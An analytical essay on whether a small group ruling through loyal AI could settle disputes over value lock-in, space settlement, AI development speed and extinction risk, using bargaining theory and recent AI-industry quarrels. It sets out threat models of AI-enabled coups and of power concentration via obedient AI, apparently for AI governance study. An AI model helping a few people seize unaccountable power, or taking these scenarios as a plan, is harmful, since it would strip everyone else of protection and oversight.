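# Disagreement among a few rulers about the long-term future: can it be settled by dividing territory and resources?

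## What would a few rulers with no one to answer to still disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do nearly all the work that people now do, including governing, policing and fighting wars. A handful of people who controlled such AI could then rule a country, or the world, without anyone else's help. A good deal of writing on AI risk deals with how such a group might take power. Once in power, its members may still disagree about which values to make permanent, whether to settle other star systems, how powerful AI should become and how much danger to accept along the way. People settle many quarrels by dividing territory or money, but it is much less clear that they could settle these the same way.

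A ruler here is one of a few people who jointly hold decisive power and depend on no wider group for it. Nobody in history fits that description, since every king and dictator has depended on many other people for power.

### Ruling without soldiers, workers or voters

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans might lose influence to AI little by little, lists labour, taxes and military service as what states get from their citizens, and adds that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. This need gives ordinary people some leverage whether or not they can vote, because soldiers can refuse to fire and workers can strike. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Whoever runs something that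 size has to convince a lot of people that it is good, or at least tolerable.

AI could let a ruler take and hold power without having to convince soldiers, workers or allies to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how this could happen. It considers AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that runs robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain. A head of state or a company boss could have the copies trained to obey one person above all others. A general strike would then achieve little, because machines would do the strikers' jobs. The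 new ruler could even replace the allies who helped with the takeover.

A few people might come to rule without a coup. Hadshar argues, in an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, that a small elite with the best AI could gain so much power that elections stop mattering. 80,000 Hours describes one way this could happen. Governments today have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and reasonably content, because such people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, that reason would disappear.

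This is uncertain, and 80,000 Hours also names forces that push the other way. Competition could put equally good AI in everyone's hands, and AI might make direct democracy easier. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer run, because a regime cannot frighten a machine or extract a confession from it, AI agents may act seditiously, and automation leaves many citizens out of work and disaffected. But angry citizens are a much smaller threat to a government whose robot soldiers obey it, so the objection depends mostly on whether anyone can make AI loyal. If nobody can, no small group will rule alone and the question of how its members would divide the future does not arise, so what follows assumes that somebody can.

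Rulers who depend on nobody can still disagree about their ultimate aims, meaning the things each of them wants for their own sake and not as a means to something else. They don't have the disputes about whom to represent that are common in ordinary politics. There, one minister speaks for farmers and another for the cities, and each finds it hard to give way because both groups have votes, taxes and sometimes guns. A ruler who depends on nobody might still care a great deal about farmers, but their welfare would then be one of that ruler's own aims, and no farmer could enforce it.

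### Lock-in

Past oligarchs also differed over ultimate aims, but the matter usually passed to their heirs, who made their own changes. AI might end that too. Lock-in means fixing values or institutions so firmly that they last for a very long time, perhaps for good. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines it more exactly. A feature of the future is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was really uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any serious chance afterwards. Human extinction counts as lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a narrow range and are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it. Under this definition, values can be locked in even if change remains possible, as long as nobody with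 the power to change course will want to.

They start with why regimes have not lasted. Foreign armies defeat them, as happened to Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders die and their successors think differently, or the army or the police change sides. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove most of these causes.

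One disagreement is about how to store values. Writing preserves them badly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A digital mind could answer such questions, whether it was a copy of a human brain or a purpose-built AI that had discussed thousands of hard cases with the founders. Digital data also need not decay. Suppose a computer keeps several copies of each piece of information and uses the version that most copies share. If each copy has a 1% chance of random damage, three copies give a wrong majority about once in 3,400 cases, and five copies about once in 100,000. Keeping the copies in different places guards against fires and earthquakes, which would damage every copy in one building at once.

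The other part is carrying out the stored aims. AI systems do not age and could fill every post, but they must keep learning about a changing world, and learning might shift their values. So whenever a hard decision came up, the institution could run fresh copies of the original system, brief them in different ways, and have them debate it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, where today the Supreme Court has to guess. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a cruder version in which a regime takes a snapshot of one perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with new copies.

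Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that all this is feasible, but say little about how likely it is to happen. They regard the parts of their argument about storing information and fending off attackers as solid, and the part about keeping AI faithful to its goals as less certain. They are especially confident that stability is possible for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by giving up all growth and invention. They think stability for trillions of years is more likely than not to be possible, leaving aliens aside.

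In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would lock in values. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values change a great deal. Software has no natural lifespan either, and it still rots. He also doubts that an AI would keep its values separate from the rest of its mind, where experience could not change them. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that AI values may be as entangled with everything else as human ones. Their answer is to consult fresh copies of the original AI, which firms have never been able to do with their founders. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises a further problem with successors. AI systems help to build the next generation of AI systems, so a guarantee about one is worth little unless that system refuses to build any successor without the same guarantee. Steering one system is already hard, and steering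 a long line of them is presumably harder. If each handover kept the original goals with 99% probability, the chance that they survived a hundred handovers would be about 37%. A regime could avoid this by freezing AI development at some point, but its rulers might disagree about whether to do so.

Rulers could care who controls lock-in even if it works imperfectly. MacAskill describes a group that can secure its power for only ten years at first, but uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. A ruler who thinks something like this might work has reason to insist on the right values at the start, since there may be no later chance to correct them.

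### Ada, Ben and Cleo

Three hypothetical rulers, Ada, Ben and Cleo, together control all the AI that matters, and none of them can ignore the other two. Ada wants to preserve human life on Earth and leave the stars alone. Ben wants as many happy digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) as the reachable universe can hold, and is willing to wait. Cleo is old and wants powerful AI soon because she hopes it will find a way for her to live much longer.

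They have four things to argue about.

The first disagreement is about which values to make permanent. Ada would like a permanent law that keeps Earth for humans. Ben would like one that protects digital minds and their right to multiply. Cleo mostly wants a guarantee that she'll still be alive and in charge. If the law they choose binds the whole world for a million years, each of them has a strong reason not to let the others write it.

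Another disagreement is over expansion into space, which Ben needs and Ada opposes. MacAskill thinks this could come up soon after AI begins to speed up technology. He estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours. If settled star systems are also easy to defend, whoever gets there first may keep them indefinitely.

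A third dispute is over how far and how fast to develop AI. Cleo wants it to advance as fast as possible. Ben needs very advanced AI eventually but is in no hurry, and Ada would stop once AI was good enough to keep Earth safe. A fourth, related dispute is over how much risk to take. A badly designed AI could kill everyone, including Ada and Ben, even if Cleo built it on her own land.

### Aims, facts and shares

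Not every disagreement between these three is about aims. Christopher Moore's *The Mediation Process* (1996), as summarised on the University of Western Ontario's course page *Sources of Conflict*, sorts conflicts into five kinds, three of which matter here. Data conflicts are about what is true, and people can often resolve them by agreeing how to collect and judge the evidence or by calling in an expert. Interest conflicts are, among other things, about who gets how much of something, and the remedy is to look for an arrangement that gives each side more of what it cares about. The suggestions for value conflicts are more modest. The sides can agree to disagree or look for a larger goal they share.

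The rulers could agree about the risk from AI and still disagree about when to build it. Suppose all three accept that building the most powerful AI now carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that fifty years of safety work would cut that to 1%. Cleo is eighty. If they wait, she will almost certainly die before they start. If they build now, she has a 90% chance of living on, assuming the medicine works. Ben hopes that digital minds will flourish for a billion years. Waiting would take away fifty of those years, or one part in twenty million, but raise his chance of getting the rest from 90% to 99%. So Cleo would build now and Ben would wait, and more research on the danger wouldn't settle their disagreement because they already accept the same estimate.

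If instead the risk today were really 1%, and Ben believed it was 10% only because he had misread a test, the dispute would be about facts. Waiting would gain him nothing, and a better test should change his mind. Ben and Cleo would have a dispute about shares if they both wanted next year's electricity from the same power stations, he for digital minds and she for medical research. Neither would object to what the other was doing, but each would want more of the electricity.

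Real disputes mix these together, and Moore's categories overlap too. Cleo has every reason to hope the risk is small, and that hope could bias Cleo's estimate of it.

### Stakes that divide and stakes that don't

Two people who share a one-room flat can divide the fridge, with one taking the top shelves and the other the bottom, and if that seems unfair they can move the line by a shelf. A stake is divisible in this sense when the parties can cut it into portions that are still worth having, and can adjust the portions until both accept. An indivisible stake can only go wholly to one side. Suppose one of the flatmates wants a dog and the other has a severe allergy. They can't split the dog, and a dog that visits at weekends still leaves hair on the sofa, so one of them has to give way completely.

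Electricity can be divided, like the fridge. Earth and the stars might be too, if Ada cared only about Earth. She could keep it and Ben could have everything else, however strange she found his plans. But she wants the stars left alone, so every star he settles is a loss to her, wherever it is. An AI that might kill everyone looks more like the dog.

It remains to ask which of their four disputes Ada, Ben and Cleo could settle by dividing territory or resources, and whether any they couldn't settle that way would break up the group. A formal theory of bargaining bears on the second question, and there is evidence on whether real people with great power differ as much as these three do. The flatmates could avoid a fight if the one who wants the dog accepted a lower rent to go without, or if one of them moved out, but Ada has nowhere to move to if Ben takes the stars and Cleo's AI goes wrong.

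## Would their disagreements be deep, and would they last?

Ada, Ben and Cleo are invented characters, written to disagree sharply. Real rulers might disagree less from the start, or come to agree more once they had more wealth than they could use and better advice than anyone has ever had. Dividing the future would then be much easier.

### Wants that never fill up

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, supposes that whoever makes society's decisions after AGI will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Rulers that rich would have little reason to fight over food, houses or medicine, but their wealth could make their ultimate aims matter more, because some desires are satisfied sooner than others. A tenth house adds almost nothing to its owner's life, while someone who wants to fill galaxies with happy minds may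 value the thousandth galaxy as much as the first.

Suppose that each time Cleo doubles her yearly spending on herself, the next dollar does her half as much good. She also cares, only mildly, about a cause. A dollar for the cause is always worth as much to her as an extra dollar for herself when she already spends $1 million a year on herself. With an income of $1 million, she gives the cause nothing. With $10 million, she spends $1 million on herself and gives the cause $9 million. With $1 trillion, she gives the cause 99.9999% of her money, although she cares about it no more than before.

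Forethought accepts this argument but warns that the motive need not be kind. A ruler might want two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand, or want ever more shrines to himself. He might have an ideology, such as a particular religion, that he could always use another star to advance. Or he might want more galaxy-sized works of art than his rival has. That last wish is especially hard to satisfy by sharing. If Ben and Cleo each insisted on having more than the other, at least one of them would be unhappy however they split a thousand galaxies.

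Billionaires' giving is some evidence about whether wealth makes people more altruistic. Forethought puts their combined wealth at around $16 trillion. If that earned 5% a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that amount. Across the population, richer people don't seem to give away a larger share of their money.

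This is decent evidence that wealth alone doesn't make people generous. It is weaker evidence that wealthy people have no causes, since a billionaire can pursue a cause without giving money to charity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk described his rocket company SpaceX in court as "life insurance for life as we know it". SpaceX's spending on rockets doesn't count as philanthropy. Today's billionaires also still want things for themselves. None of them can buy an extra century of life, which is what Cleo would buy first.

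Patience also matters, because a ruler who doesn't mind waiting will save more and so come to own more. If Ben and Cleo started with equal wealth, and his grew by 5% a year while hers grew by 2.5% because she spent half her returns, he would have about eleven times as much as she did after a century. If nothing interfered for long enough, wealth would pass to people with patient aims, whether good or bad. Forethought adds that there may not be time for this if the rulers make the big decisions early and make them permanent.

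Ada and Ben might not notice for a long time how far apart their views are. People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, partly because these help with almost any goal. Forethought compares someone who thinks a good life is a pleasant one with someone who thinks it is one in which you get what you want. Both would start by curing diseases. With enough technology, though, the first might come to think the best life is one of uniform bliss in which a person hardly wants anything, and the second might think that worse than an ordinary life. Ada and Ben could likewise spend decades ending poverty together, and disagree only once Ben wanted to launch his ships.

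Rulers would also feel less pressure to conform. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage after the American government had pressed the church hard to give it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Much of the world's moral agreement may have come about this way. Only Ben and Cleo could put such pressure on Ada.

### Would thinking harder bring them together?

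AI could settle many of the rulers' disputes about facts and point out mistakes in reasoning that they would admit to once they saw them. Forethought expects AI to become better at ethics than any human, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that even our most celebrated philosophers can barely do philosophy. Each ruler could also run billions of simulations of what he would believe after thinking for millions of years.

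Forethought still doubts that the rulers would come to agree. People's views may look similar now because people have done very little moral reflection. Small differences could grow with more reflection, just as two people who set out from the same spot on headings ten degrees apart are less than two metres apart after ten metres but about seventeen miles apart after a hundred miles.

Whether their views would converge again depends partly on whether people can discover moral truths. Moral realists think that they can, and that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. If so, Ada and Ben might eventually come to believe the same thing about the stars. They might still not act on it. Forethought expects that the truth would strike most people as weird, even alien. Some philosophers hold that believing an act to be wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they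 are right, a ruler who suspects that morality is demanding may prefer not to learn more, as people sometimes avoid a lecture about giving to charity. Others hold that a person can believe an act is wrong and have no motive to avoid it. If that is true, Ben could accept that he ought to leave the stars alone and settle them anyway.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. A common version of their view is that what is right for Ada is whatever she would want after thinking as carefully as possible, in the way she would choose to think. On this view, she and Ben have no shared moral truth to converge on. Forethought's main argument here is that moral views have many "free parameters", details that a view has to specify but that logic and evidence leave open. Two rulers who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted the greatest possible total of happiness, would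 still have to agree on what happiness is, which brains or computers produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has ever had. Forethought likens such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. The rulers would also have to agree on how to reflect, for example how much to trust a strong intuition when it conflicts with a simple theory.

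So Ben could disagree with a second Ben. One might fill his galaxies with minds enraptured by music while the other preferred quietly contented ones, and each would think the other had wasted his half.

This argument is weaker evidence about conflict than it seems. Forethought asks whether people would find the correct moral view and act on it, because it thinks that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. Rulers can live in peace without doing so. They could all come to hold the same false view, or differ over details that matter little to any of them. The two Bens have something to quarrel about only if each cares what happens in the other's half, or wants that half for himself. Ada does care what happens in Ben's half, but not because of free parameters.

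### The case that secure power makes people kinder

A more hopeful argument starts from psychology. Most people wish others more good than harm, and they behave better when they feel safe. The cruel rulers of the past were never safe. They needed other people's labour, rivals might kill them, and subordinates lied to them. In the late 1950s, for example, the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple the region's meat production, and slaughtered so many animals trying that he crippled production for years.

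A ruler with obedient and very capable AI would have none of these problems. He could make all his subjects rich with a single instruction. He could ask the AI whether his critics had a point, and safely listen to the answer because the critics couldn't hurt him. According to this argument, over decades or centuries most rulers would come to roughly agree that everyone should live freely and well, while keeping a large reserve for their own projects. Supporters accept that a true sadist with this much power would be a disaster, and that the evidence is indirect, since nobody has ever held power so securely.

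This argument is partly convincing. Many atrocities had a practical purpose, such as extracting rubber or grain, and a ruler who needs nothing from his subjects has no such reason to hurt them. But the argument works best for one ruler, or for a few who share a single AI that none of them can turn on the others. Ada, Ben and Cleo are not safe while any one of them might overpower the rest, and rivalry is supposed to be what made past rulers worse. They would therefore have to settle their dispute before they had the security that was meant to make it milder.

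They might not have centuries either, since Cleo is eighty. Ada already has reason to insist on her law at the start, and she might want it even more if she expected an AI to talk her out of it later. Forethought suspects that most people, if they could meet the person they would become after endless reflection, would find that person unpleasantly alien and ignore their advice. Politicians tend to pick advisers who already share their outlook and ask them how to act on it. A ruler could easily use an AI the same way, even one that never lied.

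Kind people don't all want the same things. Ada wants something like an Earth that stays almost the same for ever beneath an empty sky. Supporters of the hopeful argument find it hard to imagine anyone choosing this, but she isn't cruel or badly informed. Good advice would probably settle the disputes that rest on mistakes, and it might make all three rulers gentler to everybody else, but Ada and Ben would still want different things done with the stars.

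### Rulers who are alike from the start

Real rulers might have less need to converge because their views would be similar from the start. People who seize power together have to trust one another beforehand, so they are likely to come from a single company or a single leader's circle of officials. Three engineers from one AI laboratory would probably differ far less than three people picked at random from around the world. A more mixed group could arise if its members gained power separately, for instance if the head of an AI company had to share control with a president.

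This is a good reason not to treat Ada, Ben and Cleo as a forecast, but a weaker reason to expect harmony. Colleagues tend to agree on the things they have had to discuss, and hardly anyone has had to decide how many digital minds there should be. As Forethought observes, many people have no view on such matters, so a close-knit group might discover its divisions only when it had to choose. People who are alike can also fight over the same job, as the Bolshevik leaders did after Lenin died.

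Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page fell out even though they had much in common. Both had made fortunes in technology, and Fortune (2023) quotes Musk as saying that they used to be close friends and that he would stay at Page's house and talk late into the night about AI safety.

### Quarrels among powerful people today

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places one of Musk and Page's arguments at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. Page described a digital utopia in which humans would merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning somebody who favours humans over digital forms of life.

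Musk told a harsher version in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the ChatGPT company he had helped to found. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. We have only Musk's word for that exchange. The vision Page described at the party was much milder, since someone can hope that people will merge with machines without being content for machines to kill them. The friendship may also have ended for a more ordinary reason. In the same testimony, Musk said that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who had worked at Google, to OpenAI.

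Many less famous people disagree in the same way. Some think a great future must keep recognisably human values. Others would welcome what they call a worthy successor, a mind or civilisation very different from ours that might take over from us. Ada would want humans to stay in charge permanently, and Ben would probably be happy to hand over control.

The quarrel over AI welfare in late 2026 is harder to classify. Anthropic trains its AI model Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a document that sets out the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, attacks this document in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He objects to a passage in which Anthropic writes that it isn't sure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally. Suleyman is sure that Claude isn't one. He argues that AIs feel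 nothing, that consciousness very likely needs a living body, and that people may find it impossible to control an AI that has learned to think it has rights.

Anthropic went further in October, when it banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models (Shanklin, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, 2026). The rule covers only extreme cases, not people who swear at a chatbot in frustration. When an interviewer asked Suleyman whether Microsoft would ever take a similar approach, he answered, "No. Not while I'm around" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, 2026).

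Much of this dispute is about facts. Suleyman's case against protecting Claude depends heavily on the claim that it can't suffer, and he doesn't say that its suffering would be fine if it could. But there is no agreed way to check. The obvious way to find out whether somebody is in pain is to ask, and Suleyman argues that Claude's answers are worthless as evidence because Anthropic trained it on the company's own doubts about Claude's inner life. If he's right, a dispute about facts could last as long as a dispute about aims. If Ada thought as he does, she would believe that Ben's galaxies of happy minds contained nobody, and nothing those minds said could persuade her otherwise.

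Suleyman may also have an aim of his own in this disagreement. He writes that AIs must remain without feelings if humanity is to flourish this century, so he would presumably oppose building a conscious AI even if he came to think it possible.

These quarrels are good evidence that people near the top of the AI industry hold views something like Ada's and Ben's, and care enough to fall out over them. They are poor evidence of how common such views are, because newspapers report billionaires' disagreements more than their agreements. They also don't show what any of these people would do as rulers. Musk could respond to Page by helping to start a rival laboratory, and Suleyman and Anthropic can each run their own models as they like, but Ada, Ben and Cleo have only one universe to share.

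### Telling an aim from a pretext

A dispute can also be about power even when everyone involved talks about principle. Musk's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of betraying its founding promise to work as a non-profit for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had lost a struggle for control and that his complaint was "sour grapes". In cross-examination, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, Savitt suggested that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. Musk had argued that AI would be safe only in the hands of people who weren't trying to make money from it, but he then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is run for profit.

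Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, testified in May that the other founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company when he died, and that Musk suggested it might pass to his children (Fortune, 2026). Altman also said that OpenAI's founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions. He was a defendant and ended up with the job Musk had wanted, so his principles deserve the same suspicion as Musk's.

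Musk probably did fear AI long before it was useful to say so. He was telling the story about Page in 2023, before he sued, and the argument at the party took place before OpenAI existed. He also gave OpenAI at least $38 million while it was a non-profit, though that is a small sum for him. It doesn't follow that fear is why he went to court. He could also easily have both motives, since a man who believes that AI could kill everyone may sincerely conclude that he is the only person fit to control it.

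Commercial interests can be a poor guide to whether a disagreement is sincere. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reports that Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic, and that Suleyman, its AI chief, said in June that it wanted to "eliminate" what it pays Anthropic for its models. He therefore has one commercial reason to criticise Claude and another to keep quiet, and we can't tell from either whether he means what he writes.

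Whether a ruler's stated aim was real or a pretext would affect what the others could offer. If Ada mainly wanted to be important, Ben might satisfy her with more land, more AI and a grander title. But she would have every reason to hide this and talk about the sacredness of the night sky, because she could win larger concessions by appealing to a principle than by admitting that she wanted status.

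Ben could try to find out whether Ada cares about the stars or about power by offering her one without the other. He and Cleo could promise never to touch the stars if Ada gives up her share of power. If she cares about the stars, she should be interested, and if she keeps finding fault with new versions of the offer, she may just want to rule. But an honest Ada might also refuse, because without power she couldn't stop Ben from breaking his promise. The opposite offer is more revealing. Ben could propose to double her share of everything on Earth if she lets his ships leave and never interferes with them. If she accepts and means to keep her side of the bargain, the stars probably mattered less to her than she said.

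## Does a stake that cannot be divided make fighting rational?

Suppose Ada turns down Ben's offer because no amount of extra land on Earth would make her accept ships leaving for other stars, and Ben still wants to send them. Either the ships go or they stay, and no court above the rulers can decide. Political scientists have asked whether fighting is rational in such cases for states, which also have no authority above them. They usually answer that some peaceful deal should be better than fighting, even when the stake cannot be divided. That answer holds up fairly well for disputes that recur, but much less well for a decision that the rulers make once and for all.

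### Why war is puzzling

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that a good explanation of a war has to show what stopped the two sides from making a deal. Both sides know beforehand that a war will destroy things, so whatever result they expect, they would do better to agree on it at the start without fighting. People often explain a war by saying that each side expected to gain more than it would lose, but Fearon argues that this doesn't explain much because it doesn't show why they failed to make such a deal.

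In his example, two people may keep $100 if they can agree how to split it. If they can't, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting would win each of them $50 on average, which is worth $30 after the $20 cost, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. These splits make up the bargaining range, the set of agreements that every side prefers to fighting. More generally, count the whole stake as 1 and let p be Ada's chance of winning it. If a war would cost her a and cost Ben b, she prefers any share above p − a to war, and he prefers any deal that leaves her less than p + b. There is always a gap between p − a and p + b as long as war costs them something.

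Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. The two sides know that there is a single true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Neither side prefers an even chance of getting everything to getting half for sure. And they can divide the stake in any proportion.

That last assumption fails if the prize is a painting worth $100 to each of them. One would get it, and the other would rather fight for an average of $30 than get nothing. So Fearon accepts that an indivisible stake could in principle make war rational. He mentions abortion and which prince should have the Spanish throne as possible examples, though neither wholly convinces him.

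He thinks such cases are rare because people can get around the problem in several ways. Whoever takes the painting can pay the other $50, and any payment from $31 to $69 leaves both better off than a fight would. This is a side payment, meaning compensation in some other good for giving way on the disputed one. They could also link the painting to a separate quarrel over a piano, so that each gets one of the two. They could take turns with the painting, a year each. Or they could draw lots, as Sicilian Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts without a war. States have used money too. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

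When states fail to do any of this, Fearon mostly blames domestic politics. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain. He doubts anyone thought of alternating the two candidates, with one reigning for three years and then the other for one, and the conventions about kings would have made that unworkable anyway. European princes had once bought, sold and partitioned land quite freely, but the rise of nationalism made that much harder for later leaders.

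Ada, Ben and Cleo are more like the princes, since no voters will punish them for selling a province. If Fearon is right about what usually makes a stake indivisible, they should find it easier than a modern president to trade land for a power station. But some of his remedies don't suit a quarrel over ultimate aims. Taking turns doesn't work for a permanent law, and if Ben's ships leave in his year, Ada can't call them back in hers. Side payments work only if the payer has something the other side wants. Ben could probably compensate Cleo easily, because she wants medicine and he could put half his computers to work on it. But Ada already has more of everything on Earth than she can use, and Ben may own nothing that matters to her as much as the stars.

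A stake that cannot be divided exposes a gap in the theory that rational parties can avoid war by bargaining. Under the Coase theorem, a general result in economics, rational people who can bargain freely will find a deal that avoids waste. In *Bargaining and War*, a survey of formal models, Baliga and Sjöström (2013) stress that the theorem assumes unlimited side payments. Where the parties can't pay each other freely, war may be efficient, meaning that no other available outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

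### Tossing a coin instead

One way out that needs no payment is to hold a lottery for the stake. Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a war over an indivisible stake is already a kind of lottery, since one side ends up with all of it and the other with nothing, and nobody knows beforehand which. War differs from an ordinary lottery only in destroying part of the prize.

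Suppose Ada and Ben each have a 0.5 chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize's value. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, to each of them. Tossing a coin for the prize is worth 0.5, because each has the same chance of winning and nothing is destroyed. If Ada were stronger and would win 70% of the time, they could use a weighted coin. She would get 0.7 on average instead of 0.56 from fighting, and Ben would get 0.3 instead of 0.24. The same reasoning works however complicated the war would be, because they only need to know how often each side would win and how much would be destroyed. Powell's argument also covers a ruler who loves taking risks, since the toss is the same gamble without the damage.

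He compares it to two companies in a dispute over a contract. If an arbitrator is about as likely as a judge to side with each of them, both save money by going to the arbitrator. But this helps only if the arbitrator's decision is binding, because a loser who can still go to court probably will.

The coin has the same weakness. Suppose it lands in Ben's favour. If Ada keeps her word she gets nothing, and if she fights she gets 0.4 on average, so she fights. Ben would do the same if he had lost. Since both can see this coming, neither has much reason to use the coin. Powell calls this a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer to fighting fails because someone would later gain by breaking it. He concludes that an indivisible stake is not a separate cause of war, because a deal better than fighting always exists but the two sides can't bind themselves to it.

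Whether a stake can be divided still affects how hard a deal is for our three rulers to keep.

An equal division gives each ruler 0.5, more than the 0.4 that a fight would bring, so the deal can hold without anyone to enforce it. After a coin toss over an indivisible stake, the loser has nothing and would do better by fighting. If Ada loses, Ben could remove her temptation to fight by giving her something worth at least 0.4 to her, but that is a side payment again, and he may have nothing suitable. Without one, the toss can work only if something other than self-interest holds the loser to the result.

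Indivisible stakes do seem to cause trouble in practice. In *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, Toft (2001) argues that talks between a state and an ethnic minority fail when the minority demands sovereignty over the land it lives on and the state regards that land as indivisible. War is less likely if only one of these is true. A state could physically divide almost any territory, so much depends on how people think about the land. Stacie Goddard, whose work Powell discusses, argues that land comes to look indivisible partly because of how leaders justify their claims to it. A president who has told the nation that a province is its sacred birthplace can't easily give up half of it. Ada has no nation to disappoint, but she might still justify a claim in a way that makes it hard for her to compromise later.

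### When there will be no second toss

People often honour a lost coin toss even when no one can force them to, because they will need the other side to honour the next one. Suppose Ada and Ben toss a coin every January for a laboratory that only one of them can use at a time, with the same numbers as before. Ben loses. If he keeps his word, he gets nothing this year and an average of 0.5 in every later year. If he fights, he gets an average of 0.4 this year, but Ada stops trusting him and they fight over the laboratory every year from then on. Fighting gains him 0.4 once and loses him 0.1 a year afterwards, so after about four years he is worse off. He should therefore let Ada have the laboratory unless he cares very little about the future.

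Now suppose the coin decides a permanent law on whether anyone may leave the solar system. If Ben loses, he gets nothing for ever by keeping his word and an average of 0.4 for ever by fighting. There are no later tosses that Ada could refuse to take part in as punishment, so nothing offsets what he gains by fighting.

The winner might cheat as well. Ada could agree to let the ships go if Ben paid her something every year. Once the law was permanent and loyal AI was enforcing it, Ben would have no selfish reason to keep paying. Ada would therefore want full payment before the law took effect, or some leverage over him that would last after it did.

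The toss would also change who was stronger. Powell shows that rational states can fight even when both know everything relevant, if power is about to shift quickly and by a large amount. Suppose Ada and Ben are evenly matched, a war would destroy a fifth of the stake, and Ben's chance of winning will soon rise from 50% to 80%. If Ada fights now, she gets 0.4 of the stake on average. If she waits, Ben will be able to get 0.64 by fighting, so she will have to give him at least that much to keep the peace, leaving her 0.36 at best. If she is patient enough to care mainly about what happens after the shift, she fights now. With these figures, any rise of more than 25 percentage points would be enough to make her fight.

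Some prizes cause such a shift by themselves. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the land would be better placed in the next war. Control over lock-in looks like an extreme case. The winner would presumably also control the AI that enforced the result, so the loser's chance of winning a later war could drop from a half to almost nothing, and a loser who meant to resist would have to do so at once.

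A slower approach might avoid this. Powell describes an earlier model of Fearon's in which one state keeps demanding a little more territory and the other keeps giving way. Each concession changes the odds of winning a war so slightly that fighting never becomes the better choice, although both states can foresee the result. War comes only if a single concession would change the odds suddenly, as giving up a mountain pass might. If this applies to rulers, Ben would meet less resistance by sending one telescope, then one probe, then a small base than by asking Ada to stake everything on one toss. Ada might well consider this gradual loss worse than losing a bet.

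### Does patience help?

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, finds that a long future can make a deal harder to reach, even though it makes the deal easier to keep. In his model, two states must choose between two possible agreements, and each prefers a different one. Both hold out until one gives in, and then they have to keep the agreement they chose. The more they care about the future, the more agreements they can keep, because they have more to lose by cheating. This is the usual reason for thinking that a long future helps cooperation. But they also value the lasting benefits of their preferred agreement more, so each holds out longer. They also mind waiting less, since a delay of a year matters little to a patient state.

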